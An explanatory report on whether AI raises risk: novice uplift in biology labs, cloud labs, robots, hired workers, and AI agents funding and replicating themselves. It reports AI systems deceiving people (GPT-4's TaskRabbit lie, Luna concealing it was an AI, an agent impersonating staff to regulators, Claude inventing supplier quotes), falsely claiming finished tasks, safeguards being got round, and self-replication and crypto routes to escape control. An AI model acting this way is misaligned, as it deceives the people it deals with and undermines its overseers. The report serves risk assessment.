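The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the ratio of success rates, and the two are close only when success is rare. News reports often confuse the two ratios.

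### Large gains on paper

UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions, or protocols, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as "almost five times more likely", but the success rate must have risen by a smaller factor. An odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 34% of AI users succeeded if 10% of the internet-only group did, or 76% if 40% did.

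In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found similarly large gains on eight sets of biology problems that people could solve on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. The study had only 57 participants.

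AI models alone often did better than novices using AI. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of virology troubleshooting, leading experts scored 22% on average and novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. Some of the gap could be because the latest models may be newer than those the novices used. But Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with models from the same period and concluded that novices weren't making full use of the AI's abilities. A novice may reject a good answer because they can't tell it from a bad one, or may never ask the right question.

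### Little change in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with some safeguards turned off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks representing parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, with no human help beyond safety training.

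Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). None of the individual tasks showed a statistically significant difference either. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, the task in the table above. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers then combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but the steps aren't independent, because someone who gets ahead early tends to stay ahead.

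These findings are compatible with AISI's because writing a protocol is only part of the work. Participants in the laboratory also had to choose materials, handle them correctly and work out what had gone wrong. Those without AI had eight weeks to find a workable procedure online, so better instructions may have been less of an advantage. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something by hand.

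Low completion rates also made a moderate benefit hard to detect. Suppose AI raises the share of people with a feasible protocol from 10% to 34%, but only 15% of those people can carry it out. In two groups of 75, about one person would succeed without AI and four with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

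The trial does rule out very large effects from the models it tested. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 25%, but the upper end of the trial's interval corresponds to only about 17%. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it, so they overestimated both how often novices would succeed on their own and how much AI would help them.

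AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows uplift by itself, because some people in Hong's trial succeeded without AI, and heavy users may be more persistent. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at growing cells.

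### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Better models could help novices a lot if they failed because the AI gave them wrong answers, but might not help much if they failed because they lacked practical skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues looked for the cause in participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks.

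They focused on a task whose first step, choosing materials, can be done entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 participants with AI had requested the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the physical work. However, many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

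That probably overestimates novices' practical skill, since people who choose correctly may also be more careful in the laboratory. The reanalysis shows that wrong advice was a real obstacle. One of the trial's researchers told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But the reanalysis doesn't show that AI gave worse advice than the internet did, because the original trial found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

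Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This suggests that a new trial could find more uplift, but no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on written plans with its models and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

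Trials measure how well people use AI as well as what AI can do. In a commentary published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models. For example, 40% never uploaded an image, although models can often spot a problem in a photograph. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that working in a group also matters, but participants in Hong's trial worked alone.

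### Knowledge that a search can't find

Some knowledge isn't public. A company's network layout, a laboratory's unpublished failures and a bank's rules for flagging payments may exist only in private records or in employees' heads. A better search engine won't find such facts, but an agent can sometimes infer them, or get them by deceiving someone or breaking in.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues argue that the term groups together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that an unsupervised beginner needs weeks to learn basic manual techniques, weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure in the right order and recognise common failures, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They think security experts rely too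 much on the hope that outsiders can't learn basic laboratory work.

Hong's trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. But about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. Jia and colleagues also point to the large numbers of biology graduates and of students who enter an international biology competition. These people usually have teachers and working equipment, so their success is weaker evidence of what someone could learn alone.

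Some questions can be answered only by running an experiment. OpenAI says people can check ideas in mathematics and theoretical computer science rigorously without physical experiments, while most advances in biology depend on laboratory work. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

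After an experiment, an agent still has to interpret the results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because existing tests mostly use clean images selected for publication. Everyday results include failed experiments and conflicting observations. GPT-6 Astra did better on the tasks than its predecessor, but models are still not reliable laboratory assistants.

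### Learning quickly from software

An agent that finds a wrong instruction for a piece of software can often discover the mistake within seconds by trying it. OpenAI says its own product, GPT-6 Astra, can install and test software by itself and troubleshoot problems it sees on the screen. An agent that can do this could find, test and correct instructions without waiting for a person or a laboratory.

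Network intrusion offers some of the same quick feedback. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed a student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on security competition puzzles. The student tried many strategies, spending little time on each, and could see which worked without first learning which was right. The study had one participant and no comparison group, so it can't measure uplift, but it shows how quick testing changes the way a beginner learns.

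In AISI's tests, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in late 2023, and the best completed about half by late 2025. Knowing more, handling longer tasks and recovering better from mistakes could all have helped, so the increase doesn't show how much better models became at finding missing information. On real networks, the risk of alerting a defender limits how freely an intruder can test what it has learned.

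### Does finding knowledge meet the four conditions?

The first condition for a cross-domain jump is that dangerous tasks in several domains need the skill. Finding knowledge meets this condition more fully than computer use does. Intrusion, weapons work and AI research all involve more specialist knowledge than any one person has. An AI system acting outside human control would also face problems nobody had prepared it for. Ordinary fraud depends less on this skill, because many frauds need persuasion and volume more than expertise.

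A lack of knowledge is less likely to be the main obstacle in all these domains at once. It may well be what mainly holds back a novice attempting intrusion, but it doesn't hold back an experienced criminal in the same way. In biology, someone with a good written plan still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* seem to agree that skill is only part of the problem. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

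Search engines, textbooks and videos are inexpensive alternatives to AI for help with public knowledge, and in Hong's trial they worked about as well. They are much worse at answering a specific question about why something has just failed. A human expert can answer it, but someone planning a crime may find it hard to recruit one without being reported. AI therefore helps most when someone needs repeated, tailored advice and can't safely ask anyone else.

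AI's ability to find and apply knowledge is also improving faster than researchers can measure it. Setting up Hong's trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. In its commentary, METR proposes two such trials a year and urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

Safeguards can slow the spread of dangerous knowledge, but people can get around or remove them. AISI's experts took about ten minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. They still got around the protections of every system they tested. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, and AISI put the best open models only four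 to eight months behind the leading closed ones. That gap leaves little time to strengthen other defences, such as screening orders for dangerous materials.

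## Can AI act in the physical world through laboratories, robots and hired people?

AI agents can run experiments in automated laboratories and hire people for ordinary physical work. In the best-documented cases, though, people set up the project, supplied the materials and dealt with practical problems. Robots are further behind, and one company's latest model completes simple chores in unfamiliar homes about half the time. Physical ability matters most for biological and chemical weapons, since most digital dangers involve little physical work.

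### How a cloud laboratory carries out an order

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers control over the internet by sending a file that specifies an experiment. Software checks the file and converts it into instructions for each machine. Robotic arms and a track then move samples between machines that dispense liquids, keep the samples warm and take measurements. The customer receives the results as data. An AI agent can act as the customer because it only has to write one file and read another.

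Language models have directed laboratory equipment since GPT-4. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes Coscientist, a system that used GPT-4 agents to run chemistry experiments. The GPT-5 project with Ginkgo Bioworks, which cut the cost of making a protein, was much larger. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues explain that GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells and tested 78 mixtures four times on each plate. It also wrote notes on what the measurements might mean. In six months the laboratory ran more than 580 plates and produced almost 150,000 data points.

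Staff prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the instructions that controlled the equipment, so GPT-5 only had to fill in a fixed template. Early on, GPT-5 noted that copies of the same mixture gave very different results. Staff tested the liquids by hand and changed some of the stock solutions, after which the typical variation between copies fell to 17%. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that such practical details still need experienced operators.

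Only two of 480 plates had serious design errors, but this makes GPT-5 look more accurate than it was. The researchers had it produce twice as many designs as they needed, because an automatic check rejected some before they reached the laboratory.

The record low cost also came from small tubes, which staff tested by hand, rather than from the automated plates. The same mixture made about ten times as much protein per litre in a tube as in a 384-well plate, probably because more oxygen reached it. The results may not carry over to other products either. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected only six.

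A later system, ProtoPilot, took over some of the work that Ginkgo's staff had done for GPT-5. According to *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), it plans the procedure, writes the code for the laboratory robots and revises the procedure based on the results. A person still chooses the goal. The paper stresses that automated experiments rarely work the first time, because reactions are inefficient, samples get lost and machines fail.

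### Who can refuse a laboratory order?

A laboratory can check who its customer is and what the customer wants. Companies that make DNA to order can verify the buyer and compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. The automatic check in the Ginkgo project instead covered plate layout, volumes and available stock to establish whether the machines could run an experiment. A harmful experiment might pass that check.

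Ginkgo's set-up limited GPT-5 to ingredients on a list. When the model proposed more than 20 others, staff had to find and buy them, and they left out most of the proposed enzymes, which weren't sold commercially. A list of approved materials can block a dangerous order even if nobody recognises the danger, but it also hinders legitimate research that needs materials not on the list.

Some research software now includes a safety check. *PEN-STACK* (2026) describes a set of tools for AI agents that design changes to genomes. The software runs a biosecurity check before sending a design to a cloud laboratory. If the check flags the design, the software refuses the request and gives the agent no laboratory instructions. The default laboratory is a mock, so the software shows where a check could go but doesn't show how many dangerous designs it would catch. Laboratories also need their own checks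 because they receive orders from many kinds of software.

AI agents also make it harder to check customers. An employee could set up an agent that orders in the name of a company a laboratory approved years ago. The laboratory would need to know who is responsible for the agent and what that person has allowed it to do.

*The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from Homeland Security News Wire, reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained biological materials, run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent or released one. Secret projects might not leave public evidence, but the public demonstrations also fall well short of this because they involved approved materials, known customers and staff who handled the supplies.

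### What robots can do

Robots now turn an instruction into movement in two main ways. A robot foundation model, trained on large amounts of video, simulation or robot data, takes in camera images and produces movements directly. Alternatively, a general language model writes code that directs the robot's control software.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed what robots could do by February 2026. Warehouse picking robots were over 99% reliable, but most other work that involves handling objects was still at the laboratory stage. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. The main obstacle was coping with new objects and places, which most demonstrations didn't test.

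The difference between 95% and 99% reliability per movement matters a great deal in laboratory work, because the risk of failure builds up over many movements, as it does over the steps of a long digital task. Physical mistakes can also be harder to undo than digital ones, since a spilled sample can't be restored from a backup.

The widely reported 12% success rate for household robots comes from simulated robots doing realistic activities, so it doesn't measure how robots perform in real homes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the figure as success on "real household tasks". eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* identifies the test as BEHAVIOR-1K, whose full title, as given in the reference list of *MESA* (2026), includes the words "realistic simulation".

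The best recent result from real homes comes from the robot company Figure. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials in 30 homes it had never seen, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's large dataset of human behaviour. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 blind-evaluated trials. These results are the company's own, and the robots only tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, all of which they had practised elsewhere.

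Unfamiliar conditions still cause many failures. In simulated tests in *X2Real* (2026), one model's success rate fell from 53.9% under conditions like those in its training to 34.3% under new ones. The three other models' success rates also fell.

General language models can now control a robot, but they are poor at grasping things. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports a November 2026 test in which nine models wrote code for a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models moved around a warehouse perfectly, but none put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they got only five dishes into the rack.

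### How fast are robots improving?

Software agents have improved faster than robots by most measures. Stanford HAI reports that success on OSWorld, the computer-use test, rose from about 12% to 66.3%. Robots' success rate on BEHAVIOR-1K is roughly what computer-use agents' was at the start of that rise, but the two tests differ too much to show how many years behind the robots are. METR's 2025 comparison also found that self-driving was improving much more slowly than software.

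Better software can still produce sudden gains on existing machines. In the humanoid test, GPT-6.2 Astra's average score, which includes partial credit, was 71.0 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In a separate experiment, Robocurve had GPT-6.2 Astra use real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright, which a person could do in seconds. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, typically taking 16.6 minutes and costing $164 in AI processing. With new control software, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, taking four minutes and costing about $13.

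A robot won't question a task, although the AI model that controls it might refuse. A person may also be watching the robot work. For example, 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot whose owners can schedule remote supervision by an expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Robots that still need this help are harder to misuse in private.

### From TaskRabbit to RentAHuman

The best-known case of an AI system recruiting a person dates from early 2023, when the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI's technical report describes how GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked them to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and carried out GPT-4's actions on the website, because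 the model couldn't browse by itself. The test showed that GPT-4 could write a convincing lie, but it didn't show that the model could hire someone unaided, and the job was done online rather than in the physical world.

AI agents can now directly hire people for jobs such as deliveries and photographs through RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. An agent can search for workers, post a job and arrange payment through a programming interface. More than 776,000 people had signed up by July, according to the platform's own count, cited in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

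There is far less evidence of finished work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks. Requesters had marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker in any of the available positions. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). The platform was only weeks old, so both results may partly reflect a slow start.

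A larger survey at the end of May, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), covered what requesters asked for but not whether anyone did it. It found 779 genuine job listings, of which 48.5% required physical action. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Only 72 listings had a label that named or linked to an agent or bot, and these came from 20 display names. Three quarters of the 72 required physical action, compared with 45% of listings labelled as human, which fits the idea that agents hire people for what they can't do themselves. But users or the platform assign the labels, and nobody has verified that an AI system controlled any of these accounts.

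Better evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run real businesses. Its agent Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, then advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Fortune (2026) reports that two people now work there full time, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

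Luna could therefore get people to do physical work for weeks, but it relied on a company to sign the lease, employ the staff and correct errors. An AI system acting against its developer's wishes would not have such a company's help, and would also need a way to pay people.

### Cost, speed and who might notice

The table compares the three routes using the best available figures. They come from different kinds of work, so they indicate rough scale only.

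| Route | Cost | Speed | Precision | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud laboratory | Mostly ingredients and supplies | Reactions took about 20 hours, and six rounds took six months | High for supported procedures | Laboratory staff, suppliers and the customer's organisation |
| Robot | $20,000 for one home model | Usually 3 to 10 times slower than people | Over 99% in warehouses, 56% for chores in new homes | Possibly nobody, unless it needs remote help |
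| Hired person | Median of $25 per worker in early RentAHuman listings | Normal human speed, after finding someone | Depends on the person's skill | The worker and the hiring platform |

Hired people are a good substitute for robots because they can open doors, handle unfamiliar objects and notice when something has gone wrong. An agent that can pay someone $25 to collect a parcel doesn't need a robot. So, at least for simple errands, the difficulty of building robots provides less protection than their test scores suggest.

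Unlike a robot, a worker can ask questions, refuse or call the police. Suppose a harmful project involves ten outside workers, and each has a 5% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 workers it is about 92%. Both figures assume that the workers' suspicions are independent, which is optimistic, because an errand that looks harmless to one worker will probably look harmless to the rest.

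Workers can report only what they can see, and they may not be able to tell that an AI is hiring them. In Mehta and Deshkumar's data, 300 of the 303 listings carried a "human" label, including every listing that software had posted through the programming interface. Luna chose not to tell some job candidates that it was an AI when it expected this to put them off, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. A marketplace can spot problems more easily than its workers because it can see all of a requester's jobs together. Seven simple rules for suspicious listings flagged 52 of the 303, and Mehta and Deshkumar judged only one of those flags to be wrong. They wrote the rules after studying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

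It is much harder to hire someone for skilled laboratory work than for an errand. Someone who knows enough to do the work is more likely to recognise a dangerous request and has more to lose by agreeing to it. Hiring less knowledgeable people avoids this problem, but their lack of practical skill would limit them, as it limited the novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

### Would better physical abilities raise several risks together?

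Physical action is central to only one of the hazard domains, biological and chemical weapons. Intrusion, online fraud and AI research happen mostly on computers that other people already maintain. A self-replicating AI system could also use rented computers for a long time, but to survive without human cooperation, it would eventually need a way to get electricity, repairs and new hardware. Robots that could provide these would remove an important limit on the most extreme loss-of-control scenarios. Those scenarios and weapons work are the clearest examples of dangers that both depend on physical ability.

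Whether physical ability is the main limit depends on who is acting. A person who wants to make a weapon can do physical work but may lack skill and materials. A robot that follows expert instructions could supply the skill, but not restricted materials. A state programme already employs skilled staff and would gain little from such a robot. An AI system without human helpers has no physical means of its own, but better robots alone wouldn't make it dangerous while it still struggles to work reliably for long periods.

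Hired people can already run errands cheaply, so better robots would change little there. Robots could matter most for secret laboratory work, where every substitute has a serious drawback. A cloud laboratory has staff and may screen its orders, and skilled workers may refuse. Robots would reduce the number of people who know about the work, even if they were slower and more expensive than a technician.

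Defenders should have more time to prepare for physical dangers than for digital ones. Market Business News cites an industry count of five million industrial robots in 2025, up 9% in a year, and at that rate the number doubles about every eight years. Most of those robots follow fixed routines. But a single weapons project would need only a few capable robots, and a software update could make existing ones more capable within days. Laboratories and DNA suppliers can improve their checks before robots that capable exist, and those checks would also stop people who don't use AI.

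## Can AI obtain money, accounts and computing power by itself?

AI agents can rent computing power and send payments when a person has given them money and an account, and some run profitable businesses in simulations. Real businesses run by AI have done worse and have relied heavily on people. Misuse rarely depends on an AI's ability to obtain these resources by itself, because the person misusing it can pay. This ability matters more for loss of control, since an AI system without human backing has to pay for the computers it runs on or steal access to them.

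### Earning, holding and spending

Servers, laboratory orders, hired workers and further use of AI models all cost money, and many sellers also want to know who the customer is. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), which tests how well AI agents run a simulated vending machine, describes acquiring capital and managing resources as abilities that many hypothetical AI risk scenarios require.

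To support itself, an agent has to earn money, keep it where nobody else can take it, and find sellers who will accept it as a customer. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an agent that uses its owner's payment card can spend money without earning or holding any, but the owner can stop the spending by cancelling the card.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At level 1, a person supplies the agent's accounts, computing power and money. At level 2, the agent earns enough to cover its costs, but the company that hosts it can still shut it down. At level 3, it also rents new machines and copies itself onto them faster than others can remove the copies. At level 4, it can revise its own methods and code when conditions change. Qu and colleagues say that no fully independent agent exists yet, but they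 consider one possible in the near term.

### What self-replication requires

Self-replication means that an AI system creates working copies of itself on other computers. It becomes a hazard when copies could spread across the internet outside human control. The consequences could range from something like a stubborn spam program to costly cyberattacks, and they might be hard to reverse. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, tests for the abilities an AI system would need to spread this way.

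RepliBench divides self-replication into four requirements:

- obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model
- installing and running copies on other computers
- obtaining money and computing power
- keeping access to those computers and avoiding human control

It has 20 families of tasks. AISI's announcement puts the number of individual tasks at 65 in the text and 86 in a diagram.

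In the resource tasks, agents had to open an account with Amazon's cloud service, which involved simulated email and text-message checks, and persuade simulated people to give them money. They also had to pass a simple "know your customer" check, which financial firms use to verify customers' identities. The seven models tested were good at using cloud companies' websites, renting suitable machines and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuasion but failed the identity check completely. AISI expected scores on that check to rise substantially because image generators had improved since the test.

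The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but the score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 6.7% of them would score 50%. A model may realistically get ten attempts at sending a payment, but a bank could block a suspicious customer after one.

UK AISI found that the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and that two models exceeded 60% on them by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at running copies of themselves on new machines and keeping access to those machines.

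AISI warns that these are simplified versions of real actions and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, which require completing several actions in a row without being noticed. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of meeting each of the four requirements, it would meet all four only 13% of the time. RepliBench is therefore better at ruling out self-replication than at showing that a model could do it. Some scores may be too low, though, because models sometimes ended a task early, refused it after recognizing that it was simulated, or reported finishing it without having done anything.

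### Simulated businesses

*Vending-Bench 2*, a newer version of the vending test, lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, each model starts with $500, and Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000.

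An agent whose only goal is profit may use dishonest methods that nobody asked it to use. In a version of the vending test where models compete, Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also broke 11 pricing truces and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a larger business with 20 simulated vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan. Over 180 days, the agents had to choose products, set prices, order stock and pay for each visit to refill a machine. The table compares the agents with a conventional program that follows fixed stock-control rules.

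| System | Final assets (yuan) | Gain per dollar of AI processing (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 1,117 |
| Conventional program | 210,970 | not applicable |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 1,920 |

All 15 runs by AI agents made money, but four of the five models earned less than the conventional program. Many also failed to learn from experience. GLM-5.3-Flash once requested more stock than the warehouse held, corrected the order, and made the same mistake five days later.

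Going by the table, processing over half a year cost about $240 for GPT-6.1 Sol and about $3 for DeepSeek, both tiny amounts compared with their gains. But the simulation supplied the machines, warehouse, suppliers and starting money. Shi and colleagues based customer demand on real sales records but had to assume the profit margins and how strongly customers react to prices.

### Real businesses

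Real shops have been much harder for AI to run. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. It lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling goods at a loss. The shop had almost no loss-making weeks after it got newer models, better tools and a rule to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It then expanded to New York and London.

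People still did much of the work. They delivered goods, filled shelves and stepped in when the agent made bad decisions, such as an onion contract that would have broken a US law. Anthropic also withheld access to a payment interface, so the agent had to ask a person before buying anything. The shop got better at earning money, but this didn't test whether the agent could safely control its own money.

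Futurism reports that the AI manager of a similar kiosk at a newspaper, which started with $1,000, ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. An agent that strangers can easily manipulate is likely to lose its savings even if it earns well.

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of two larger businesses. One, a café in Stockholm, took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. But Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that the café's balance fell from 300,000 kronor to 18,486 in under three months. Set-up costs may explain some of the drop, but at that pace the money would soon run out. The agent also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

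Reports conflict on whether Andon Labs' AI-run shop in San Francisco made a profit in its first weeks. *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) reports that, twelve days after the shop opened, one of the company's founders claimed it was making a profit. Three days later, The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) described the shop as "limping along". *When an AI agent opens a new store*, which draws on news coverage from the shop's first weeks, puts its total revenue at only $2,000. Two full-time employees together work about 160 hours in two weeks, so $2,000 would pay them $12.50 an hour and leave nothing for rent or stock. A real profit therefore seems unlikely.

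### Freelance work and trading

An agent can earn money by selling digital work, which requires no rent or stock. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. The projects included animation, game development and architectural design. At that rate, an agent would fail 39 jobs for each one it completed, and clients would probably stop hiring it. Today's models would probably do better, and narrower coding jobs should suit them more.

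Earning money from cheap writing takes less skill. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The figure comes from a social media post by the agent's creator, and one week doesn't show that the income would last.

Agents can also trade stocks or cryptocurrency around the clock, but so can conventional trading programs, and a strategy stops working when many others copy it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes the best-known success, in which an agent called Terminal of Truths promoted a joke cryptocurrency in its wallet until the holding was worth more than $1 million. Its success depended on public attention, which few agents can expect to attract. Qu and colleagues note that most agents with their own wallets rely on issuing such coins, so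 a change in one platform's rules could end their income.

### How agents pay

Payment companies are making it easier for AI agents to spend money. Marino and Juels describe x402, a standard that lets websites charge agents directly, and the Agent Payments Protocol, which a group of payment companies introduced for purchases by agents. Other products let an agent use a person's existing bank account or card network. With these products, a person usually remains responsible for the account.

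UK AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions instead of only reading or analysing data. AISI counted what developers offered and didn't check whether the tools worked, so the trend doesn't show how much money agents move.

Some developers want to remove the human sponsor. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes programmable wallets that agents would use to pay for their own computing power and hire other agents. It argues that agents without control of their own money will always depend on people.

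### Where identity checks still apply

An AI agent can hold money without a legal identity by using a cryptocurrency wallet. Any person or program that has the wallet's secret key can control the money in it. No name is required, and generally no single company can block or reverse a payment. Criminals exploited these properties long before AI agents existed. A bank account, by contrast, normally belongs to an identified person or company, and the bank can freeze it.

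Cryptocurrency doesn't remove every check. Marino and Juels explain that governments can still require customer identification by exchanges, which convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and by companies that store customers' keys. Issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can also freeze funds. But enforcement is uneven, and some exchanges barely check their customers. An agent can also avoid converting its money by buying only from sellers that accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues found such sellers for both AI model access and cloud computing.

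Landlords and DNA suppliers may also check identity for reasons unrelated to payment. Cryptocurrency can therefore help an agent much more with renting a server than with equipping a laboratory. A person who lends the agent their name, willingly or because the agent deceived them, can get around many of these checks.

Irreversible payments are also dangerous for the agent. Marino and Juels report that one agent sent someone $450,000 in cryptocurrency instead of a $100 tip, and that an attacker tricked another into sending $100,000. A bank might have stopped or reversed these payments. An agent that controls its own wallet has no such protection, so it needs to be more reliable than one that works under supervision.

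### Can an agent cover its own costs?

Qu and colleagues give a simple condition for an agent to fund itself over some period, such as a week:

expected income ≥ AI processing + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

Their own examples allow a rough test of whether an agent could cover its costs. One AI company reports that its model costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous work. An agent that earned $200 a week from blog posts would have $32 left, but if the other four costs together added 20% to the running cost, it would lose $1.60 a week. An agent that needed only 40 hours of processing a week would have about $160 left before other costs.

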